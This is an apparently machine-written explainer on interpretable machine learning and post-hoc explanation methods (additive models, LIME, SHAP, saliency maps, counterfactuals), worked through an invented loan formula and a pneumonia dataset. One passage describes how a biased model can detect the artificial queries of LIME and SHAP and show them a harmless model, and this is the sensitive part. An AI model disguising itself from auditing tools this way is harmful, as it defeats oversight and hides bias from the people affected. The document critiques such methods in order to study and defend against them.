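The link function g converts between the outcome and the point total. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. A total of 0 then means a probability of 50%, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

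The model adds together a separate function of each input, so a reader can plot each function as a curve and see that input's full effect on the prediction. If two inputs interact, the developers can add a pairwise term, fij(xi, xj), and draw it as a heat map.

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released a widely used version called the explainable boosting machine. "Boosting" means building a model from many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. For a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, training goes like this:

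1. The algorithm gives everyone the same prediction, the log-odds of death in the training data. If 10.9% of patients died, this is about −2.1.
2. It sorts the values of each numerical input into bins, such as narrow age bands, which makes the trees faster to build.
3. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors using age alone. Suppose this tree finds that predictions for patients over 80 should be 0.5 higher. The algorithm multiplies the correction by a low learning rate, say 0.01, and so adds only 0.005.
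4. It fits the next tree using only the next input, perhaps heart rate, and carries on until every input has had a turn. Then it returns to age.
5. After thousands of rounds, it adds up all the age trees to make the age curve, and does the same for every other input. This is possible because no tree used more than one input.
6. It ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and trains terms for the best ones in the same rotation.

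*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the binning. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies the method to sideways ground movement and gives the starting value and the typical number of rounds, 5,000.

Because the steps are tiny, the model divides credit among related inputs, and their order hardly affects the result. If it made the full correction for age first, it would also credit age with the effects of everything that tends to come with it, such as having several illnesses. To make a prediction, the finished model looks up each input's points, adds them, and converts the total to a probability.

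### Reading the loan model

The bank's original formula is already an additive model with one pairwise interaction, 20SL, so a steady income adds 30 points when debt is high and 50 when it is low.

The interaction makes the model harder to read. An applicant with a steady income, low debt and a short credit history scores 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 = 80, and the last 20 points come from the combination of income and debt. Nobody can say how many points income contributed without first choosing a rule for dividing those 20. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) makes this objection to pairwise terms in general and proposes giving an input several curves, each of which applies under a stated condition. In its model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am the hour adds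 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

For the bank, this would mean an income term worth 50 points if debt is low and 30 if it is high, and a debt term worth 10. Each fact then has a single contribution. But an applicant with a steady income who looks only at the debt term would expect to gain 10 points by paying off a loan. The real gain is 30, because low debt also makes the income worth 20 more points. The method's charts mark such hidden jumps with a dotted line and an arrow. This is an improvement, but the value of income still depends on debt, and the applicant has to notice the line to see that.

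On 24 datasets, the conditional models never did clearly worse than additive models without interactions. Explainable boosting machines with pairwise terms were clearly more accurate on 11 of the 24. In a study of 25 people, participants answered 54% of questions about the bicycle model correctly using the conditional curves, against 34% using a main curve and heat maps. All participants saw the two kinds of chart in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference.

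### What the pneumonia model had learned

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another method learned readable rules, and on one dataset it learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

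Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they had no way of knowing what similar mistakes the networks contained. They chose logistic regression, a simple linear model, instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

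Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

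| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The differences are small, so the main finding is that the readable models performed no worse on this dataset. The asthma pattern appeared again, as a graph that anyone could inspect. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They did not report doctors doing this in a working hospital.

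Deleting the asthma term only partly fixes the model, which then predicts risk as if asthma made no difference. Without hospital care, patients with asthma have a much higher risk than average. Redrawing the graph would require an estimate of that risk, which cannot be obtained from the data because so few of these patients went without intensive treatment.

The graphs also led to questions that nobody had asked in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the dataset turned out to contain no values in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. A readable model makes such problems easier to find, but the reader still needs medical knowledge to notice them.

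### Concept bottleneck models

The pneumonia dataset contained findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, but no images. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, automates the step from image to findings. A neural network looks at the image and gives a score for each of a list of named concepts. A second, simpler model then uses only those scores to produce the answer:

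image → concept scores → answer.

To train the first part, people have to label many images with the concepts. But a doctor can then see which findings led to the answer. If a finding is wrong, the doctor can correct it and the second part recalculates the answer. The first part remains a black box, so nobody can read how it arrived at a finding such as a collapsed lung. Rudin and colleagues list the method among those that make image models more interpretable without losing accuracy. They call a model partially interpretable when people can follow only some of its calculations.

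The concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose hospital staff use a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the network can recognise its images. If the developers train both parts together to predict death, the network may learn to score a collapsed lung as 0.98 on portable images and 0.93 on others. The second part can then learn to treat 0.98 as a sign of a higher risk of death. A doctor sees "collapsed lung" in both cases and can't tell that the type of machine affected the prediction. Corrections become unreliable too, since changing 0.93 to 1 may also make the second part treat the patient as bedridden.

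Developers can prevent the second part from learning such a code by training it separately, on the yes-or-no labels that people gave. But it can then use only the findings on the list, so the model will predict less well if doctors left out one that matters.

### Curves that can trade places

Additive models can be misleading to read when their inputs are closely related. Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal, such as the same income recorded on two forms. The formulas 2x1, x1 + x2 and 3x1 − x2 all give identical predictions, but the third has a negative weight on x2, so a higher income on the second form appears to hurt the applicant.

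Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, set out the general case. If some function h1(x1) is always close to another function h2(x2), then for any number Δ,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) ≈ [f1(x1) + Δh1(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δh2(x2)].

Δ can be anything, so the data don't determine which pair of curves is right. This problem can arise even when the inputs are neither equal nor linearly related.

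They demonstrated this with artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, X1, X5 and X6. X5 was roughly the square of another input, X3. A model using the three correct inputs had a typical error of 0.528, and one that used X3 in place of X5 had an error of 0.539. Noise in the data made an error much below 0.5 impossible. Someone reading the second model would conclude that X3 affects the outcome directly, and its accuracy would give almost no hint of the mistake.

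One proposed remedy penalises the model for correlation between its curves. Zhang and colleagues found that this left nonlinear dependence between the curves. When two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model pick one arbitrarily. The researchers suggest showing experts several models that predict about equally well, so they can see which curves differ between models.

The curves still show accurately what the model computes, which is enough for a bank that wants to check its own calculations. But a doctor who reads them as facts about disease can make serious mistakes. Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the graphs of related inputs. This is also a reason to edit the asthma term in the finished model rather than remove asthma from the data and retrain, because an input such as wheezing could then pick up part of the same false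 pattern.

### Models too large to follow

A decision tree 20 questions deep can have over a million leaves, although any one patient answers only 20 questions. Lipton therefore distinguishes the effort of following one case from the effort of understanding the whole model. Following one case may be enough for a patient who wants to check a single decision, but an auditor looking for dangerous rules needs to understand the whole model.

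Explainable boosting machines tend to grow with the data. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that ordinary boosting can ignore a useless input, whereas rotating through the inputs during training gives every input at least one term. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which an expert could read in full. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. One of these patients had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, which made the high prediction easy to understand. But someone would have spotted an asthma rule in that model only if it ranked high for a patient they happened to examine.

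### Inputs that mean nothing to the reader

A short model can still be hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree with at most three levels that was trained to recognise digits from the brightness of individual pixels. It was right half the time and did much better than a tree of the same size that used understandable features such as the number of corners. A person can easily follow its three questions, but there is no apparent reason why those pixels matter.

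Loan data can have the same problem. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan because "character" was too low. To avoid such inputs, they asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about physical signs of smoking. They then kept the five best-understood of the ten most predictive inputs in each dataset. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better. They recruited the volunteers through personal contacts, and a bank would need to ask its own applicants.

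## Explaining a prediction by the weight of its inputs

Feature attribution is the usual way to explain a prediction by a model that nobody can read directly. It gives each input a number for its share in the output. A refused applicant might learn that the lack of a steady income lowered their score by 40 points and debt lowered it by 20. These numbers are post-hoc explanations, so they may not be faithful to the model.

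The invented bank's formula, 20 + 30S + 10L + 20SL + 10H, is simple enough to check explanations based on input weights against. The refused applicant has only a long credit history (H=1) in their favour and scores 30, but approval requires 60.

### LIME: a small model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near a single case. LIME only needs to run the model, so it works on any black box:

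1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, delete words at random; for a picture, grey out random patches.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Pick out a handful of inputs that matter most, then fit a small linear model to the recorded outputs, with similar copies counting for more. The slopes of the small model are the explanation.

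In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. Ribeiro and his co-authors set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The analyst chooses the width σ. A small σ makes LIME ignore all but the closest copies.

To explain the bank's refusal, we keep the credit history fixed and vary the other two facts. Each changed fact multiplies a copy's weight by w, so the copy with both facts changed has weight w². (LIME's formula gives the same weights if D² is the number of changed facts and w = exp(−1/σ²).) The table compares the bank's scores with the fitted scores for two values of w.

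| Steady income (S) | Low debt (L) | Weight | Bank's score | Fitted score, w = 1 | Fitted score, w = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 25 | 29.2 |
| 1 | 0 | w | 60 | 65 | 63.2 |
| 0 | 1 | w | 40 | 45 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 1 | w² | 90 | 85 | 77.2 |

With w = 1, the fitted model is 25 + 40S + 20L. With w = 1/4, it is 29.2 + 34S + 14L. The bank and the applicant are the same in both cases, but income is worth 40 points in the first explanation and 34 in the second, and low debt is worth 20 points in the first and 14 in the second.

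The interaction term, 20SL, causes the difference because a linear model has to spread its 20 points over the two slopes. A wide neighbourhood gives more weight to the applicant with both advantages, so more of the 20 points end up in the slopes. As w shrinks towards zero, the slopes approach 30 and 10, the true effects of changing one fact alone. Both sets of slopes are the best fit for their weights, but somebody had to choose those weights, and an applicant who receives only the slopes can't tell which weights were used.

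Real models have too many inputs for LIME to try every combination, so it samples them. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro's team could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. They thought the method was fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) challenged this, showing that sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation. Ribeiro's team accepted a more basic limit. If a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the small model fits and reporting the result to the user.

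### Shapley values and SHAP

The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among people whose contributions depend on one another. To explain a prediction, treat the inputs as the people and the output as the proceeds. The calculation also needs a baseline, a reference input with which to compare the case. Start from the baseline and switch its inputs, one at a time, to the values they have in the case. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment of its switch, over every possible order of switching:

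φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and T runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(T) is the model's output when the inputs in T take their values from the case and the rest take theirs from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before i.

Suppose the baseline is an applicant with all three advantages, who scores 90. The refused applicant scores 60 points less.

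- If income changes first, the score falls from 90 to 40, a loss of 50. If debt has already changed, it falls from 60 to 30, a loss of 30. Each happens in half of the orders, so income's share is −40.
- Debt costs 30 points if it changes first and 10 if income has already changed, so its share is −20.
- Both applicants have a long credit history, so its share is 0.

The shares add up to −60. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this calculation into wide use under the name SHAP. They set three requirements:

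- Local accuracy: the contributions plus the baseline output must equal the model's actual output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case must get a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up contributions, only Shapley values meet all three. LIME generally doesn't. With w = 1, for example, the fitted model gives the refused applicant 25 points when the true score is 30, which breaks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of sample weights for which LIME's regression returns Shapley values exactly, and called this method Kernel SHAP. Exact calculation is usually impractical because a model with 30 inputs has over a billion sets T. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of them.

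People regard SHAP as better founded than its rivals mainly because of its uniqueness proof. The proof establishes how to divide a difference in output among the inputs, but the difference itself depends on the baseline, which the proof doesn't determine.

### What the applicant is compared with

SHAP software normally compares a case with the average over a population, usually the training data, rather than with one chosen person. The third row below uses the average score, which is 50 if the bank's eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

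| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three advantages (S=L=H=1) | 90 | −40 | −20 | 0 | −60 |
| No advantages (S=L=H=0) | 20 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Average applicant | 50 | −17.5 | −7.5 | +5 | −20 |

Every row satisfies Lundberg and Lee's requirements. The second correctly explains why this applicant scored 10 points more than somebody with nothing in their favour, but it's useless to a person who wants to know why the bank refused them. A bank that wanted to avoid an argument about income could choose that baseline and truthfully report that only a good credit history affected the score.

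A population baseline raises another problem when inputs are related. Computing v(T) requires values for the inputs outside T. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over people who match the case on the inputs in T. Because this is hard to compute, they also allowed a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent and takes the missing values from the whole population.

The original definition and the shortcut can give different answers. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants own a car. Its model ignores this, but car owners nearly always have a steady income. Under the original definition, learning that someone has no car lowers their expected score, so not having a car gets a negative contribution even though the model never uses that information. The shortcut correctly gives it zero. But the shortcut runs the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with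 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may be nonsense.

### Gradients and saliency maps

Engineers can calculate a neural network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. When the input is a picture, they can colour each pixel by the size of its gradient to make a saliency map. Ideally, the map's bright areas are the parts of the picture that mattered to the prediction.

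If each fact in the bank's formula can take any value between 0 and 1, the refused applicant's gradient is 30 for income, 10 for debt and 10 for credit history. Credit history counts as much as debt, even though the applicant's history couldn't be better. A gradient describes the effect of a small change from the applicant's current values and doesn't use a baseline.

Gradients can also miss inputs that matter. If a network is already almost certain that a picture shows a bird, a slight change to the beak will barely move the output, so the beak's gradient is close to zero. Erasing the beak might still change the answer. Integrated gradients deal with this by moving in a straight line from a baseline b to the case x and averaging the gradient along the way:

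IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

On the path from the applicant with all three advantages to the refused one, the gradient for income falls steadily from 50 to 30, averaging 40. Income drops by 1, so its contribution is −40. Debt gets −20 and history 0, the same as the Shapley values. Integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values on other formulas, but with both methods the contributions always add up to the difference from the baseline.

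For pictures, the baseline is often a completely black image. A black pixel doesn't differ from this baseline, so its contribution is zero even if the network recognised the object by its dark colour.

### Maps that ignore the model

Researchers had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a map cannot help debug a network if a different network would have produced the same map. They ran two tests of this on Inception v3, a large photo-recognition network, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

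One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. The other test shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network to memorise them. That network matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of its training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

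Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of a late layer to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the pixel values stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird stayed visible long afterwards. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted a map of a network that could no longer recognize birds.

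Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the picture's difference from the baseline, so the shape of the picture remains visible in the resulting map. Adebayo and colleagues obtained similar-looking maps from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

The ranking of methods from these results is now mainly of historical interest. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as plain gradients did. The more general warning from 2018, that a map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned, still holds.

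### Disguised models and conflicting explanations

Nobody designed Adebayo's networks to mislead, but a company might design a model that does. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that the owner of a biased model can exploit this by adding a component that recognises artificial cases. Real applicants then get the biased model's decisions, while the explanation software gets a harmless model's decisions and describes that model instead. If the invented bank refused every applicant from one ethnic group but ran its published formula whenever LIME queried it, LIME's explanations would list only income, debt and history.

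Slack's work shows that such a disguise is possible, but not whether any lender has used one. The disguise matters most when the company under investigation also supplies the explanations. An auditor who compares decisions on real applicants could still find the bias.

Honest explanations can also conflict. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites that work among the evidence that different methods tend to give widely different results for the same prediction. The refused applicant has already received several explanations: 40 and 20 from LIME with a wide neighbourhood, 34 and 14 with a narrower one, 30, 10 and 10 from the gradient, and a different set of Shapley values for each baseline. Anyone can trace each disagreement to a choice somebody made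 when the formula is this short, but a user who gets two conflicting explanations of a large network's prediction usually has no independent way to decide between them and may keep the one they prefer.

### What the numbers cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models, a positive contribution for income doesn't imply that earning more would help a loan applicant. An applicant who sees a positive contribution will probably conclude that it does.

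The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP or integrated gradients. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

A case with a single input shows why such methods fail. Take an applicant who earns 30,000 a year and a baseline of zero income, and compare two models:

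- Model A gives one point for every thousand earned, so the applicant scores 30.
- Model B does the same with a steeper start, reaching 35 points at 25,000. It then takes away one point for each further thousand, so the applicant also scores 30.

Both models give 0 at the baseline. Income is the only input, so a complete method has to assign it +30 in both. Yet a raise would help the applicant under Model A and hurt them under Model B. The attribution depends on the difference in the model's output between the baseline and the applicant, while the applicant wants to know whether earning more than they do now would raise or lower that output.

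Bilodeau and colleagues proved the general version. Given any behaviour near the applicant and any number as the contribution, a rich enough class of models contains a model with exactly that behaviour and that contribution. They then considered a user who has only the attribution and tries to tell two kinds of model apart, such as models whose output rises with income and models whose output falls. In the worst case, the user's chances of recognising each kind add up to no more than 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

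The theorem applies only when the inputs can take a range of values, the baseline lies some distance from the case, and the models can bend freely in between, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. Because it concerns the worst case, SHAP could still do well on the models people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They used five standard tabular datasets, one about credit approval, and three standard image datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's actual output. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict if raising or lowering the input would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

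SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because they describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and users would have had no way to know beforehand which one to pick. The experiments are strong evidence against using SHAP to advise people what to change, but they used small networks and deliberately local questions, so they don't show that SHAP is useless for every purpose.

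### Inputs that travel together

An attribution can describe the model perfectly and still mislead people about the world. This can happen, for example, with a suppressor variable, an input that does not predict the outcome on its own but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) mentions suppressors as one difficulty in interpreting ordinary linear models.

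Suppose a lender records each applicant's total monthly pay and any one-off bonus included in it, but only regular pay predicts repayment. A good model subtracts the bonus from the total and gives, say, one point per 100 of the remainder. One applicant has total pay of 2,500, including a bonus of 500. The average total is 2,100 and the average bonus is 100. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each input's weight by its distance from the average, so total pay contributes +4 points and the bonus −4.

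The model does use the bonus in this way, but the applicant is likely to conclude wrongly from "bonus: −4" that the lender penalises bonuses or that people with bonuses repay less. The applicant's regular pay of 2,000 is exactly average, and the two contributions only make sense together.

Related inputs also make attributions unstable. The additive curves of Zhang and colleagues could trade places without affecting accuracy, and the same can happen in a black box each time a bank retrains it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained models on 77 public datasets, changing only the random numbers that start the training. They report that in 68% of the datasets, some inputs swapped places in SHAP's ranking of overall importance. They argue that when inputs are closely related, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and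 avoid ties. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing.

The argument is plausible, but the 68% needs independent confirmation. It comes from a preprint that misstates Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. Also, the survey ranked inputs over whole datasets, so it doesn't measure how often one applicant's explanation would change.

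### Explanations that rule nothing out

From 2018 to 2022, critics mostly showed that particular methods fail at particular tasks. In 2025, Günther and colleagues asked what must be true of a model for an explanation of one prediction to reveal anything about that model.

Suppose an outsider knows what type of model a bank uses but not the model itself. Hearing the bank's decision on one applicant rules out every model that would have decided differently. An explanation may rule out more, but Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set than before. They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random data.

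By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees or gradients about smooth functions in general. A deep tree can match one applicant's SHAP values exactly and treat the next applicant in almost any way. The explanations become informative if the outsider also knows that the tree is shallow, or that the function changes slowly and without sharp bends. They therefore fail for the complex models that people most want explained.

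An explanation that is "not informative" can still be correct. A gradient, for example, correctly gives the effect of a tiny change on this applicant's score. But people usually want to learn something from an explanation about how the model behaves beyond the single case, and they can't do that without a further guarantee. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply one, either by disclosing how simple or stable the model is or by showing that the explanation holds for a whole region of similar cases.

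### What attributions are good for

Defenders of attributions can say that most of these failures come from using them to answer questions they weren't designed for. A Shapley value is an input's share, under a stated rule, of the difference between an output and the baseline's output. For the refused applicant and the applicant with all three advantages, −40, −20 and 0 are the correct shares. They were not meant to show what the applicant should change or what causes people to repay loans.

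This is a fair defence of the mathematics, and it also explains why the rule should appear next to the numbers. It is less helpful to someone with a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then testing the model on it directly. In one of their examples, an investigator wants to know whether a network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on a picture. If the network's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect the reaction over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is feasible for someone with access to the model, but the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

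In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reject the narrow defence. They argue that a post-hoc explanation has to be simpler than the black box, because a complete match would make the model transparent and the explanation unnecessary. They conclude that every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument rules out too much, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be correct about one case, as a map can leave out most of a town and still show the way to the station. The argument is sound against anyone who presents a few contributions as a full account of how a model reasons.

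Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for debugging, and LIME provided an early example. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier to tell posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would have done much worse on text from anywhere else, and no one could have known this from its test accuracy.

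Attributions are well suited to debugging because a developer can check them. Someone who suspects the word "Posting" can delete it, retrain the model and test it on new text, losing an afternoon if the suspicion is wrong. The refused applicant can't run this kind of check, so an unfaithful explanation could lead them to work for months on the wrong problem. An attribution that is adequate for the bank's engineers may therefore be too unreliable for its customers.

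### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), a group that includes most of the 2025 team, propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever supplies an explanation attach a card stating what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. The card would give other users some of the information a developer has. The group designed one card for counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and another for SHAP.

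The SHAP card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor may draw three conclusions, none of which is safe:

- Similar patients have similar SHAP values for age. They may not, because a complex model can change abruptly between two nearly identical patients.
- This patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because a 53-year-old patient has a SHAP value of zero. But the SHAP values of the other inputs may change with age too. The model might, for example, treat chest pain during exercise as more or less serious depending on how old the patient is.
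- Predicted risk rises with age, because a chart of SHAP values against age slopes upwards. In one of their examples the chart slopes upwards while the patient's predicted risk actually falls with age.

The last two conclusions would be safe if the model were additive, like the readable models made of one curve per input. Each SHAP value would then depend only on its own input and match that input's curve exactly. Günther and colleagues proved that if each SHAP value barely depends on the other inputs within a region of similar cases, the model is nearly additive there.

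To make the card, the software takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and plots their SHAP values against age. It then changes only the age of each neighbour and reruns the model. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the chart as a rough guide to how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning that the chart does not show this.

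A similar card for the refused applicant could show that debt accounts for −20 points compared with an applicant who has all three advantages, and that low debt would add 10 to 30 points, depending on income. For this applicant, it would add 10. The range is too wide for the reader to treat the 20 as a prediction.

The cards shift the work of interpretation from the reader to the provider, who can run the extra tests that the reader cannot. Günther and colleagues have not yet shown that readers benefit. They leave user studies to future work and concede that the SHAP card is technical. The cards also depend on the provider's honesty. A bank willing to disguise its model from LIME could also disguise it from the tests behind the card, unless someone independent runs them.

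## Counterfactual explanations and the legal right to reasons

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision, and a counterfactual explanation tells them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank telling someone who earns £30,000 a year that it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. They wanted companies to give people such explanations after every automated decision, favourable or not. A company could do this without revealing how its model works, and the applicant wouldn't have to understand the model.

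The applicant refused by the invented bank has only one of the three advantages, a long credit history, and scores 30 when approval requires 60. Adding a steady income would raise the score to exactly 60, and the applicant would get the loan. Adding low debt instead would raise it only to 40, and the bank would still refuse. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "you would have got the loan if you had a steady income". Debt is not part of this explanation, although the Shapley values gave it a third of the shortfall. Both explanations are correct, because debt accounts for part of the gap between this applicant and one with all three advantages, but paying it off would not be enough for approval.

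### Finding the nearest approved applicant

Wachter and colleagues keep a model's parameters fixed and adjust the input, whereas developers training a model keep the data fixed and adjust the parameters.

Their algorithm looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's actual data, y′ is the desired output, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. λ weights the penalty for missing the desired output. The algorithm starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

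For the refused applicant, let y′ be 60 and let d be the number of changed facts.

| Change | Score | Distance | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 900λ |
| Steady income | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Low debt | 40 | 1 | 400λ + 1 |
| Both | 90 | 2 | 900λ + 2 |

When λ is 0.001, changing nothing has the lowest total, 0.9. For every λ above 1/900, a steady income has the lowest total.

Real data need a more careful measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. These are the answers for one student with a below-average prediction, using three measures of distance:

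| Measure of distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's actual data) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American GPAs normally stop at about 4, so the first answer is impossible. It arises because the plain measure treats one GPA point and one exam point as equally large changes, although exam scores vary much more. The researchers preferred the last measure,

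d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the median on input k. Adding absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The experiment also exposed a racial bias. For both black students, the nearest counterfactual included being white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not include race, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual that leaves out race therefore doesn't show that a model is free of racial bias.

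### Choosing among true answers

Anyone who can run a model can check a counterfactual by making the change and running the model again. This is an advantage over LIME, whose slopes depend on a width the analyst chose. But several counterfactuals can be true at once.

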